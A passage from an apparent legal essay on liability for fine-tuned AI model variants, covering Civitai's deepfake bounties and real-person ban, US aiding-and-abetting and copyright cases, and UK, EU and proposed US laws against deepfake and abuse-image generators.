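Civitai users could post "bounties", which are requests with a reward attached. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) studied 4,847 of them. About 62% were for a LoRA model. The average reward was $6.00 for sexual or otherwise mature requests and $5.30 for the rest. A custom model may have cost somewhat more, because these averages include requests for single pictures and exclude private payments. Of the 323 bounties for likenesses of real people, 289 were for women and 31 for men.

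The share of these variants that people wanted for sexual images is harder to estimate. Only 0.2% of the "Celebrity" variants were tagged "nude", while 14.5% were tagged "sexy". Civitai's rules gave creators a reason to avoid the more explicit labels, so the true share is probably higher than 0.2%. Hawkins and colleagues chose, for ethical reasons, not to generate any images, so they couldn't test what the variants could produce.

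Copyright law does little to protect the people in the pictures, because nobody owns a copyright in their own face and the copyright in a photograph usually belongs to the photographer.

### Civitai and the payment firms

Civitai opened in November 2022 and at first allowed models of real people. It later introduced the bounties, and 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces 'Bounties' for Deepfakes of Real People* reported at least one for a private person with no significant presence online. 404 Media also reported that, after its investigation, Civitai stopped its own image generator from accepting prompts that combined celebrities' names with sexual terms. The change did not affect anyone who ran a downloaded model at home.

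By late 2024, Civitai banned sexual or suggestive pictures of real people and let anyone ask it to remove their likeness. Hawkins and colleagues pointed out that a creator could still publish a model capable of making sexual images, as long as the sample pictures were innocent. Civitai had also banned bounties for real people in August 2024, but Ghosh and colleagues found that these bounties continued. The site was supposed to display a warning on such requests, but it was missing from 10 of the 24 sexual ones.

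Pressure from payment firms had more effect. In spring 2025, it led Civitai to stop creators from earning money on content depicting real people and to make that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that the site still lost its card processor and would suspend card payments from May 23.

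On May 22, Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) announced that the site would remove every model and image of a real person. The ban also covered harmless pictures, including fan art of Indiana Jones, because Harrison Ford played him. The company called it "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners". It also cited new laws, including the Take It Down Act, which the United States had adopted that week. The payment firms probably mattered more, since Civitai said it had to finish the change within the week to prepare for their service.

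A payment firm can act much faster than a court and doesn't have to ask whether a model has substantial lawful uses. This explains why the ban worked quickly and why it was so broad. The ban removed models that people might have used for political satire, and models of people who had agreed to them. Civitai said it was working on ways to verify consent, which might allow some models of consenting people to return.

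Maiberg (2025), in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, expected the ban to hamper production of non-consensual pornography, at least temporarily. Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models, but first left them available to their uploaders for a short time, and users organised to save them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found more than 5,000 models on Hugging Face under names such as "Test model". The users kept a separate index of them, so the files on Hugging Face had no label showing whom they depicted.

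A host can still recognise a copied file by its hash, as LimeWire's filter did with songs. Civitai now refuses to publish a model file that is already live under another creator's name, according to Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026), so such matching is evidently practical on a large site. Hugging Face could have compared its files with the ones Civitai deleted, though it would have missed any that users had altered or retrained. Tensor.Art also restricted celebrity models because of pressure from payment firms (404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*), which left fewer sites that would host them.

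Civitai later announced that it had regained card payments through Civitai Green, a version of the site without sexual content. In April 2026 the company split its business between civitai.com, for safe content, and civitai.red, for mature content, according to TechTactician's *6 Sites Like Civitai*. Civitai does not appear to have lifted its ban on depicting real people.

Civitai's fine-tuning business has since grown. Releasebot records that customers can train LoRA models on the site and, since November 2026, hire other users to make them, with Civitai holding the payment until the customer accepts the work. Before first publishing a variant of one particular base model, creators must confirm that they had the right to train and share it. Lime Wire asked its users for a similar promise, and the judge gave it little weight. Civitai now trains, hosts and helps to sell variants, so it does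 at least as much as the Hangzhou platform that lost the Ultraman case.

### The share of fine-tuning that is harmful

None of these studies can show what share of all fine-tuning is harmful. Even for Civitai alone, the estimate is rough. Wagner and Cetinic's *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) analysed 230,000 models from the site, and the 34,439 "Celebrity" variants would be about 15% of that number. But the two teams collected their data separately, and not every picture of a celebrity harms anyone.

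The share of variants that depict real people also depends heavily on the platform. In the sample that Hawkins and colleagues examined closely, it was 18% on Civitai and 4% on Hugging Face. Part of the difference may come from how they selected variants, because on Civitai they counted only LoRAs. Neither figure can be used to estimate the share on a service whose customers mostly fine-tune models to sort contracts.

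Public counts can be too low because they leave out variants that people keep on their own computers or share in private groups, which may well be the worst ones. They can also be too high because they can count the same model twice if its creator posted it on two sites. In the studies of novelists, the researchers made the variants themselves, so the results show that an author model is cheap and effective, but they don't show whether many customers have ordered one.

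The missing figure may not matter much in an American contributory infringement claim against a whole service, because even a site where 15% of the variants infringed copyright would have substantial lawful uses. The figure would matter more to a judge who weighed lawful against unlawful use, as Posner did, or to a Chinese court considering how likely a service was to lead to infringement.

Hawkins and colleagues could study Civitai because its variants were public and named. Only the operator of a private fine-tuning service could make a similar count of the variants on it, and the operator has little reason to publish a figure that copyright owners could quote in court.

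## Harms outside copyright and laws against purpose-built tools

Most of the people depicted in Civitai's celebrity models had no copyright to enforce, and neither does someone who loses money to a model fine-tuned to write fraudulent emails. These victims have to rely on privacy law, fraud law or criminal law. A provider can't raise the substantial non-infringing use defence against those claims, but it may not need it, because a victim who sues a company over a customer's deliberate wrong often has to show that the company aided and abetted it. Two recent Supreme Court decisions make this difficult when the company sells the same thing to everyone. Legislatures can also make it unlawful to build or supply a tool for a particular purpose.

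### Social media and the Istanbul attack

On January 1, 2017, Abdulkadir Masharipov killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul for ISIS. A victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under an American statute that covers anyone who aids and abets international terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". According to JD Supra, the family alleged that the companies knowingly let ISIS use their sites and recommendation algorithms to recruit, raise money and spread propaganda.

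The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). It required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing", as quoted in Jones Day's *US Supreme Court Narrows Scope of Liability Under Antiterrorism Act* (2023).

Justice Thomas, who later wrote the Cox opinion, accepted for the purposes of the case that the companies knew ISIS was using their sites. But ISIS had opened accounts on the same terms as everyone else, and the algorithms matched posts to likely viewers whatever the posts contained. The companies then mostly stood back, and failing to act is rarely enough for liability unless the law imposes a duty to act. The family also hadn't alleged that Masharipov used the sites to plan the attack, so it couldn't connect the sites to the attack. Thomas pointed out that nobody would normally call a phone company an accomplice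 to drug deals arranged by phone.

Thomas left open the possibility that a platform might be liable if it deliberately chose to promote one terrorist group's posts. A company might also be liable if it provided a routine service in an unusual way or sold the group something especially dangerous. The weaker the connection between the company's help and the attack, the more evidence of deliberate participation Thomas required.

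A fine-tuning provider can compare its automated training to the algorithms, since its machines treat every dataset alike. However, a victim of a deepfake variant can show a much closer connection than the family could, because the provider trained the model that produced the picture. She would still have to show that the provider knew what it was helping with, and she would probably fail if nobody looked at the dataset.

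The Court resolved a companion case, *Gonzalez v. Google*, on the same ground. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* notes that this let the justices avoid a question about Section 230, a 1996 statute that protects online services from liability for information that others provide. A website could invoke Section 230 if a user made a variant elsewhere and uploaded it. A provider that trained the variant itself has a weaker argument, because the statute doesn't protect a company that helped create the information.

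### Gun manufacturers and Mexican cartels

Mexico sued seven American gun manufacturers and a distributor over weapons that traffickers took across the border to drug cartels. A 2005 statute bars most suits against the gun industry over crimes that others commit with its products. It has an exception for companies that knowingly break laws on selling or marketing guns, so Mexico tried to show that the manufacturers had aided and abetted illegal sales by dealers.

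All nine justices held that Mexico had not plausibly alleged this (SCOTUSblog, *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*). Mexico's first allegation was that the manufacturers kept supplying dealers they knew were selling to traffickers. Justice Elena Kagan answered that most of the manufacturers sold to distributors, not dealers, and that Mexico hadn't identified the dealers in question. Justice Jackson wrote separately that Mexico was faulting a whole industry for practices that legislatures had declined to prohibit (Howe, 2025, *Justices reject Mexico's suit against gun manufacturers*).

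Mexico also complained that the manufacturers had not imposed controls on their dealers, such as a ban on bulk sales. Kagan treated this as a failure to act, writing that a manufacturer "is not an accomplice to every unaffiliated retailer" that it fails to keep within the law (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson*, 2025).

Finally, Mexico said that the manufacturers designed guns, including military-style rifles and pistols with Spanish names, to appeal to cartels. Kagan replied that the rifles are legal and popular, and that many law-abiding Hispanic Americans may like the pistols. This reasoning is very close to the Sony defence, because the Court declined to infer that the manufacturers had designed their products for criminals when those products also had lawful buyers.

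Kagan contrasted the manufacturers with the mail-order drug firm that lost *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943). Morphine had lawful uses, but the firm sold a small-town doctor far more of it than his patients could have needed, and offered discounts to encourage him to buy more. The firm's other customers did not help its defence, because the case was about what it did for one buyer.

A fine-tuning provider would be in a similar position if it gave a volume discount to a customer ordering hundreds of models that generate sexual content depicting private women. Someone at the company would need to have noticed the pattern, which an automated service can easily miss. But aiding and abetting law allows a court to consider a single customer's orders, so the provider could not defend itself merely by pointing to the 99.7% of its jobs that are lawful.

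The gun decision may also protect AI companies less than it first appears to. Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity* stresses that the decision concerned an exception to a statutory immunity, and AI companies have no equivalent statute. A person harmed by a variant can also sue for negligence. She would argue that the provider was careless and wouldn't have to prove that it joined in the wrong. But she would have to persuade the court that the provider owed her, a stranger, a duty to prevent a customer's crime, and American courts are often reluctant to impose one.

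### Section 1201 and tools for breaking digital locks

Congress created a different kind of rule in 1998 for tools that break the digital locks on copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a DVD. Section 1201(a)(2), which is still in force, prohibits making such tools, offering them to the public or otherwise trafficking in them. The text in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems* covers any "technology, product, service, device, component, or part thereof" that meets one of three tests:

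- It "is primarily designed or produced for the purpose of circumventing" a measure that controls access to a work.
- It "has only limited commercially significant purpose or use other than to circumvent" such a measure.
- The seller, or someone acting in concert with the seller and with the seller's knowledge, markets it "for use in circumventing" such a measure.

A seller has to pass all three, so a product with substantial lawful uses can still be unlawful. In *Universal City Studios v. Reimerdes* (2000), film studios sued over DeCSS, a program that decrypted DVDs. Its defenders said people needed it to play their own discs on Linux computers. The trial judge held that a device could satisfy the Sony test and still violate section 1201.

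The words "component, or part thereof" also resolve most of the unit of analysis problem. Under them, a court could consider a LoRA add-on separately from the base model without borrowing the reasoning of the disc drive case from patent law. If someone trained an add-on to break the encryption on e-books, its ability to draft emails would not help them in court, because nobody would pay to use it for that.

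The maker who sold this variant would plainly be liable. Neither a general fine-tuning service nor the base model would be primarily designed for breaking encryption. But the provider might be liable for delivering the add-on, since the prohibition covers anyone who provides a forbidden product. The first test refers to the purpose for which the tool was designed or produced, but it is unclear whether this means the customer's purpose or the provider's. The same question arises over tailoring under Cox.

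Section 1201 is much less useful to a novelist. A variant that writes out her book doesn't break a lock that she or her publisher put on it. She could argue that the base model's safety training was the lock, since Liu and colleagues found that fine-tuning made models reproduce books they had withheld. But the statute requires a measure that gives access with the copyright owner's authority, and the developer didn't ask her before training the model to withhold the book.

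### The British offences

Two British offences also depend on what someone made a tool for. The first, in section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, covers images of child sexual abuse. It will be a crime "to make or adapt a thing for use for creating" such images or for facilitating their creation. It will also be a crime to possess, supply or offer to supply a thing made or adapted for that use. A "thing" includes a program, electronic information and a service, so the offence can cover both a LoRA file and a website that runs it. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

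In late August 2026, the official legislation site still marked this offence, which is in the *Sexual offences and offenders* part of the Act, as not in force.

The second offence, in section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, has been in force since June 29, 2026. It is a crime to make, adapt or supply a thing "for use as a generator of purported intimate images", meaning fake intimate pictures of a person, and the maximum sentence is three years. The test is whether a reasonable person would consider, in all the circumstances, that the defendant made or supplied the thing for that use. A defendant can avoid conviction by proving that they "took all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using it without the depicted person's consent.

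The word "adapt" fits fine-tuning almost exactly. Someone who trains a base model on abuse images has adapted it, and the first offence, once in force, would cover both the variant and its maker. It would not normally cover the base model's developer, because a general image model is not made for creating abuse images, even if it can produce them.

A fine-tuning provider's position is harder to predict because its machines do the adapting, but at the customer's request. For the abuse image offence, a defendant charged with possession or supply has a defence if they can prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what the thing was, but this defence doesn't cover making or adapting. A prosecutor would presumably still have to show that the provider, and not only its customer, adapted the model for making abuse images, because English courts usually presume that a serious crime requires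 a guilty mind. The House of Lords debate on the phrase "made or adapted for use" doesn't resolve this (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister, said only that the changes were minor and would make the offence clear and consistent across the United Kingdom.

Both offences have an exception for internet services that store what users provide, if the service didn't know what it was storing and removes it promptly on finding out. This exception would help a website like Civitai when it hosts variants that users trained at home. It may not help a provider that trained the variants itself, because the customer provided the pictures, not the model. The American safe harbour for hosts raises the same difficulty.

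The reasonable person test makes the intimate image offence easier to apply to a service. If a company offered one-click training from a few photographs of a woman and displayed sexual examples, a jury could convict it without proof of what its managers intended. The company would have a defence if it had taken reasonable steps, which gives it a good reason to check consent and filter its outputs.

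The abuse image offence covers possession, so it could make some safety work harder for researchers who keep an illegal generator to study it. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* explains that a separate power in the Act lets a minister permit organisations to possess these generators for purposes such as testing.

### The European ban on "nudification" systems

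The European Union added two prohibitions to its AI Act in July 2026, and they have applied since December 2, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (2026). They cover AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without explicit consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine for a prohibited practice under the Act is €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

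Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), putting a system on the market is unlawful if making such material is "the intended purpose of the AI system". Regardless of purpose, it is also unlawful if the system's design, training or features make such material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification", and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures".

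Under this second test, a provider can't avoid the prohibition by showing that its system has many lawful uses. An image generator that millions of people use for landscapes is prohibited if it can also reliably undress people in photographs and has no adequate safeguards. A company that installs good safeguards can keep selling a model that is capable of making such images. The regulation's preamble lists possible measures, including cleaning the training data, filtering prompts and outputs, detecting abuse and responding to notices.

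The word "reproducible" recalls the Ultraman case, in which the Hangzhou court thought a LoRA model's consistent output made infringement easier to foresee. A variant that produces one woman's face every time is similarly predictable. But a variant that shows her clothed may be harmless until someone combines it with a base model that generates nudity well. If a website offers both the variant and the base model, along with a button for generating pictures, the combined system can be judged as a whole.

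Much will depend on what counts as a "significant technical modification", which the regulation doesn't define. If fine-tuning counts, the developer of a base model isn't responsible under the second test for what the model can do only after someone fine-tunes it. That seems right for a developer whose original model refuses such requests and contains little sexual material. The same argument would be a poor excuse for a hosted fine-tuning service, because the service itself trains the model on a customer's photographs and the customer only has to upload them.

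The ban is better suited to companies that run websites than to the individuals who train most of these variants. It prohibits use only by a "deployer", which the AI Act defines to exclude personal, non-professional activity. A man who makes deepfakes of a colleague at home for his own use therefore probably falls outside the ban, though criminal law may still apply. Similarly, under the Act, supplying a system counts as putting it on the market only when it is part of a commercial activity. Such supply can be free of charge, but a hobbyist who posts a LoRA file may not be acting commercially. A file of weights may also not be an "AI system" until someone adds it to software that can run it.

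### The NO FAKES bill

An American bill, the NO FAKES Act, would give every person a right over realistic digital copies of their voice and appearance. It also contains a rule about products, modelled closely on section 1201. The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) would make it unlawful to offer the public a product or service in any of three situations:

- It is "primarily designed to produce" unauthorised digital copies of "a specifically identified individual".
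- It "has only limited commercially significant purpose or use other than" producing such replicas.
- The seller, or someone acting in concert with the seller and with the seller's knowledge, promotes it as designed to produce them.

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill, and it reached the Senate's calendar on June 24, 2026. It then needed votes in both chambers and the president's signature.

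A published LoRA model of one actor would fit the first test almost perfectly. Because the bill refers to a specifically identified individual, a court can consider that model alone, whatever else the website hosts. The same wording makes the bill weaker against an app that undresses anyone in an uploaded photograph, because the app's designers had no particular person in mind. The European ban clearly covers that app, but it would allow a model of a fully clothed actor made without the actor's consent.

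Under the bill, the maker who publishes the variant would be liable only if they actually knew it was an unauthorised product or deliberately avoided knowing. A website that hosts users' uploads would generally be liable only if it had received a notice or deliberately avoided receiving one. A site whose main function is distributing such products would lose this protection.

The product rule probably wouldn't cover a private fine-tuning job, because it applies to products made available "to the public", and a provider that trains an actor's likeness for one customer delivers the variant only to that customer. The actor could still sue whoever published the resulting pictures. The base model would be safe unless its developer promoted it for copying particular people. The version introduced in May provided for this fairly directly by protecting the supplier of a general product from liability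 for replicas that other people published, unless the product itself failed one of the three tests.

### Who counts as the developer of a variant

The rules discussed so far depend on what a tool is for or what it predictably does. Other rules apply to whoever developed the model, so it matters whether fine-tuning makes a customer or a fine-tuning service a developer.

The AI Act imposes duties on the provider of a "general-purpose AI model". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act still defines such a model by its ability to perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". The provider must, among other things, document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 explain when someone who modifies such a model takes on these duties. The indicative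 threshold is that the modification takes more than one-third of the computing power used to train the original.

Hardly any fine-tuning job comes close to the one-third threshold. Alibaba's Qwen team reported training its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. The computing power used in training is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so a customer would have to fine-tune Qwen3-8B on about 12 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. That is about 8 million times the 1.5 million tokens used in the small job priced earlier. At $0.44 per million tokens, it would cost about $5.3 million, compared with 66 cents for the small job.

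If the modifier doesn't know how much computing power the original model used, the guidelines use a threshold of one-third of 10²³ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²². (The threshold is a hundred times higher for the most powerful models, which the Act regulates more strictly.) Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so the same job on a model with 8 billion weights needs about 6 × 8 billion × 1.5 million = 7.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, which is still less than 1/400,000 of the threshold.

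The computing threshold is sensible for documentation requirements, since it would be unreasonable to make everyone who fine-tunes a model to sort contracts document a general-purpose model. But computing power is a very poor measure of how harmful a variant is, since the deepfake models on Civitai took little of it to train. The ban on nudification systems has no such threshold, so a company can't avoid it by keeping its training jobs small.

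Members of the US Congress have proposed making AI developers liable to third parties, meaning people outside the company and its customers. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft in early December 2026, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

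The word "unintended" limits what the SAFE AI Act could do about purpose-built variants. Its liability rule would fit well if a fine-tuned agent deleted a stranger's files while trying to complete an ordinary task. It would fit less well if a deepfake variant produced exactly the picture its user requested, because the harm would come from a person's deliberate choice. A victim could argue that the base model's developer never intended that use, but this would stretch a rule about model behaviour to cover how people use models.

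## Applying the tests to four kinds of fine-tuning service

The 100,000 fine-tuning jobs, of which 300 produce variants with no lawful use, could take place on several kinds of service:

- A developer publishes the weights of a base model. Customers download it, fine-tune it on their own machines and have no further contact with the developer.
- A provider trains variants on its own machines and hosts them privately, so only the customer who ordered a variant can use it.
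- A platform trains variants and shows them in a public gallery, where other people can use them.
- A provider sells help with one narrow use, such as a ready-made recipe, a dataset or the time of its engineers.

Many companies do more than one of these things. Civitai, for example, offers both training and a gallery, so a court might have to judge each activity separately.

### Inducement

Any of the four could be liable for inducement, because that liability depends on what the company did to encourage infringement. Having no further contact with customers is not a defence, since Grokster could not control its users and still lost. A developer that published a model along with instructions for making it reproduce a bestseller would face a similar risk.

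The evidence may come from ordinary material. The law firm Robinson+Cole warns in *Copy That* that tutorials, example prompts and default workflows can read like a how-to guide, and that templates for near replicas of branded characters suggest a product sold for infringement. In *The Supreme Court Clarifies Intent is the Touchstone for Contributory Copyright Liability*, Beach, Getzelman and Webb (2026) add contracts and user agreements. A private host probably produces the least such evidence. A gallery produces more, especially if the platform chooses which variants to promote. MiniMax's advertisements show how damaging such choices can be.

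When a provider sells its engineers' time, their work for a customer can be evidence of inducement. The Supreme Court in Grokster didn't treat ordinary technical support as inducement, and that should protect an engineer who repairs a customer's file. It would be much harder to defend an engineer who studied a variant's output and adjusted the training until the variant repeated a novel more exactly. If this happened in one of the 300 jobs, the provider could be liable for what that customer did, and the 99,700 lawful jobs would be no defence. The novelist would still need separate evidence of encouragement for the other 299.

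### Is the variant the service provided?

Tailoring is harder to judge, particularly for a private host, because the result depends on whether a court counts the lawful uses of the whole service or of one variant.

The host can argue that it sells every customer the same service. It runs the same code at the same price whether the file contains contracts or a pirated novel, and only the customer's choice of data makes the variant unlawful. The host knows that a few customers will upload infringing material, but under Cox that knowledge is not enough to establish intent.

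Justice Sotomayor's Supreme Court concurrence in Cox gives the host a useful example. She objected that the majority's rule would let an internet provider knowingly sell a connection to a company whose website "exclusively hosts illegally obtained copyrighted material" without being liable. That customer makes no lawful use of the connection, so she must have understood the majority to be counting the uses of internet access in general. If one such customer doesn't make the connection a tailored service, it is hard to see why 300 would.

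The copyright owner can answer that the pirate website's connection was the same as everyone else's and could later carry lawful films. The host's machines, by contrast, made each of the 300 variants, and they store each one and run it whenever the customer sends a prompt. Together AI charges separately for hosting. A novelist could therefore argue that running the variant is a separate service whose only use is to copy her books.

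The wording of Cox helps her a little. According to the text on FindLaw, a company has the necessary intent if "the provided service is tailored to that infringement". "That infringement" seems to refer to what a particular user did. But Justice Thomas then defined tailoring by what a service is capable of, and he was not considering a service that makes something different for each customer. Ochoa criticises him for overlooking the difference between a product and a continuing service, whose provider can stop serving a customer once it learns that the customer intends to infringe.

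Both sides can use the numbers to support their case, so it helps to ask what the host could have known about each job. Suppose it checked all 100,000 jobs with software that caught 99% of the unlawful variants and wrongly flagged only 1% of the lawful ones. It would flag 297 unlawful jobs and 997 lawful ones, so more than three-quarters of the flagged jobs would be lawful. A court that inferred intent merely because the host had made an unlawful variant would be relying on a fact that the host couldn't reliably have detected, even with a very good filter.

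The novelist might reply that the host was wilfully blind. Ochoa quotes the patent law test from *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), which requires the defendant to believe that a fact is highly probable and to take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Recklessness is not enough. A host that knows only the overall rate has reason to think any particular job has a 0.3% chance of being unlawful, which is far below a high probability.

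Her case is much better if she sends the host several pages that one variant copied from her novel and the host keeps running that variant. If the court assesses the service as a whole, she has still shown only that the host knew about the copying, and she loses. If it assesses the variant alone, she can show that the host supplied something with no substantial lawful use and knew what it was for, which is roughly what the patent statute requires. This seems the best version of the argument against the defence, because the host would not be liable for the other 299 variants until it learned about them. But it requires extending Cox, and a trial judge who followed that opinion closely would probably assess the whole service.

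Beach and colleagues expect copyright owners to distinguish Cox by arguing that AI companies can see users' prompts more easily than an internet provider can. That is true of a host, though Thomas's rule doesn't depend on how much a company can see. They also expect developers whose models run inside other companies' products to argue that they can see little about the people using those models.

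The developer of downloadable weights has the easiest case. Its customers made the 300 variants elsewhere, so it never supplied them. Even a court that preferred a narrow unit of analysis would have to consider the base model, which has many lawful uses.

A gallery is in a weaker position than a private host. The platform offers each variant to the public under a name, often with sample pictures, so a court could reasonably treat each variant as a separate product. That makes the variants more like the scripts in the NVIDIA case, although NVIDIA wrote those scripts itself, whereas a gallery's customers choose the training data.

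The NVIDIA ruling is a more direct problem for a provider that supplies a recipe or dataset, because that provider chose the narrow use. Engineers who build a variant to order are harder to classify. As Microsoft argued in New York, custom work isn't tailored to infringement merely because it is custom. But an engineer who has read the dataset cannot credibly say that machines did all the work without the provider's knowledge.

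### Vicarious liability

A provider that wins on tailoring can still be vicariously liable if it could control the infringement and profited directly from it.

The developer of downloadable weights normally can't control what people do on their own machines. According to Loeb & Loeb, when Judge Tigar dismissed the vicarious claim against NVIDIA, he contrasted the company with a defendant that kept centralised control and could police or block users. A private host is much closer to that defendant.

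Direct profit is less certain. At 66 cents each, the 300 unlawful jobs would earn the host $198 out of $66,000 in training fees. The small share may not matter, since the Ninth Circuit held in *Ellison v. Robertson* (2004) that the benefit need not be a substantial part of the defendant's profits. But a judge might still want evidence that infringement attracted customers, which was missing in the NVIDIA case.

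In the Cox litigation, Sony Music asked the Supreme Court whether a defendant need only expect profit from the business in which infringement occurs, or whether the profit must come from the infringing act itself. The Court declined to take up the question in June 2025, according to Ochoa. A fine-tuning host might be liable on either reading, because the customer pays for the job that copies the book.

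The music publishers' suit against Anthropic over song lyrics provides some support for this. In its *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2025), the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the publishers' amended secondary claims proceed. Loeb & Loeb reports that the publishers had plausibly alleged that Anthropic benefited financially when its model Claude produced their lyrics. The publishers later dropped these claims, so the order is only modest support.

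A gallery faces a greater risk, because popular characters and authors may draw people to the site, as popular songs drew them to Napster. But the hosting safe harbour may help if a user trained the variant elsewhere and uploaded it. A host can lose that protection if it profits directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control. Ochoa explains that courts require "something more" than the power to remove material to find such control, since every host that obeys takedown notices has that power. A gallery could therefore meet the ordinary test for vicarious liability and still be protected by the safe harbour, provided it satisfied the other conditions.

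For a company selling fine-tuning recipes or its engineers' time, much depends on where the job runs. NVIDIA's customers ran its scripts themselves, whereas engineers who supervise a job on the provider's machines can stop it at any point. A fee for building a copying tool would be an unusually clear example of direct profit.

### The duty of care in China

The choice of unit matters less in China, where the result depends mainly on what each company should have known and how it responded.

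A developer that only publishes weights is unlikely to learn about the 300 variants, so it would probably not be liable unless it encouraged infringement. A private host would be at risk if it ignored a valid notice from a novelist, or if an employee had seen that a dataset was plainly a pirated book.

The Ultraman and Medusa decisions are the closest authority on galleries. If the 300 variants appeared on the home page under the names of famous characters, the platform would resemble the one that lost in Hangzhou. If the platform had reviewed models before publication and missed a few, it could rely on the Shanghai decision. Other Chinese courts don't have to follow either ruling.

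A company that supplied a recipe for copying a named author would have trouble claiming it was unaware of the use, and a court might find it instigated the infringement. If the company also chose the pictures or books, it could face direct liability, which both LoRA platforms avoided.

### The results compared

In the table, "decided" means a court has given a final ruling on similar facts or the rule is settled. "Early ruling" means a judge has tested only the allegations. "Inference" means the result follows from cases about other products. None of the American cases was about a fine-tuning service, so the American results are less certain than those for Chinese galleries.

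| Service | Inducement | Tailoring | Vicarious liability | Chinese duty of care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | Liable if the developer promotes infringement (decided for file-sharing software in Grokster) | Protected by the base model's lawful uses (inference) | Unlikely, because the developer can't stop users (inference) | Unlikely without encouragement (inference) |
| Private hosting | Liable if the host encourages infringement, but there is usually less evidence (inference) | Probably protected, unless a court judges the variant alone (inference) | Serious risk, because the host can stop the job and earns a fee from it (inference) | Must act on a valid notice (decided rule); what it should notice unprompted is unclear (inference) |
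| Public gallery | At risk if the platform promotes infringing examples (early ruling in MiniMax) | Uncertain for each published variant (inference) | Greater risk if infringing variants attract users; the safe harbour may help (inference) | Depends on how obvious the infringement was and what precautions the platform took (decided in Hangzhou and Shanghai) |
| Recipes, datasets or engineers | Supplying the tool may be enough (early ruling in Nazemian) | Unprotected if the tool has no other purpose (early ruling in Nazemian) | Depends on who runs the job (inference) | High risk, because the provider chose the use (inference) |

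### Who makes the copy?

A provider that is itself the infringer can't use the defence. A hosted provider's servers copy whatever the customer uploads when they store the dataset and load it into memory for training, and the fine-tuned model may be able to reproduce the text.

American courts require volitional conduct for direct liability, which means that the defendant must have done the act that caused the copy. A company is not directly liable just because it owns the computer that made the copy. The requirement comes from *Netcom* (1995), in which an internet company's computers automatically reproduced a work that a user had posted. The judge refused to hold the company directly liable because there should be "some element of volition or causation".

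The best-known application is *Cartoon Network LP, LLLP v. CSC Holdings, Inc* (2008), decided by the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit. Cablevision, a cable company, planned a video recorder that customers could operate by remote control but that kept the recordings on Cablevision's hard disks. When a customer picked a programme, the system automatically saved a copy in space reserved for that customer. Television and film companies sued before the service began. They alleged only direct infringement, and Cablevision waived any fair use defence, so much of the case depended on who made the copies.

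The trial judge thought Cablevision did, because it owned and maintained the equipment, chose the channels and had a continuing relationship with its customers. The appeals court reversed. Cablevision had acted deliberately when it designed and ran the system, but the customer ordered the copy of a particular programme. The judges saw no important difference between this customer and someone pressing record on a machine at home.

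The court distinguished Cablevision from a copy shop whose employees make course packs for professors. An employee operates the machine at the customer's request, whereas an automatic system carries out the customer's command. Cablevision was more like a shop that charges people to use its photocopier.

The court also considered the system's buffers, which briefly held data from every channel before anyone asked for a recording. Cablevision was clearly responsible for this buffering, but no data stayed in the buffers for longer than 1.2 seconds. Under the Copyright Act, something is a copy only if it lasts for "more than transitory duration", so the buffered data didn't qualify.

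A fine-tuning host could apply the main part of this reasoning to the uploaded dataset. The customer chose the novel, uploaded it and ordered the training, and so arguably made the copies. That choice gives the host one advantage over Cablevision, which selected the channels its customers could record. The ruling on buffers would not help the host, because a dataset may stay on its servers until the customer deletes it, and even a short training job lasts for minutes.

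The argument is much weaker for a provider that sells its engineers' time. If an engineer loads the novel and starts the job, the provider looks like the copy shop. A company that supplies a dataset of pirated books has a similar problem, because it has done some of the copying itself before any customer places an order. A gallery may also be directly liable for the pictures it displays from its own servers, unless the hosting safe harbour protects it.

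It is also hard to say who makes the copies that a variant produces. Cablevision's customer got exactly the programme he had selected, but a fine-tuned model may also reproduce passages from books that the customer never uploaded, as Liu and colleagues found. The customer supplies the prompt, but it is a stretch to say that he selected those passages. The Second Circuit observed that Cablevision had far more control over its video-on-demand service, for which it chose the individual programmes in advance, than over its remote recorder. A developer that trained the base model on those books has a role closer to Cablevision's in video-on-demand than in remote recording.

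### The volition argument in AI cases

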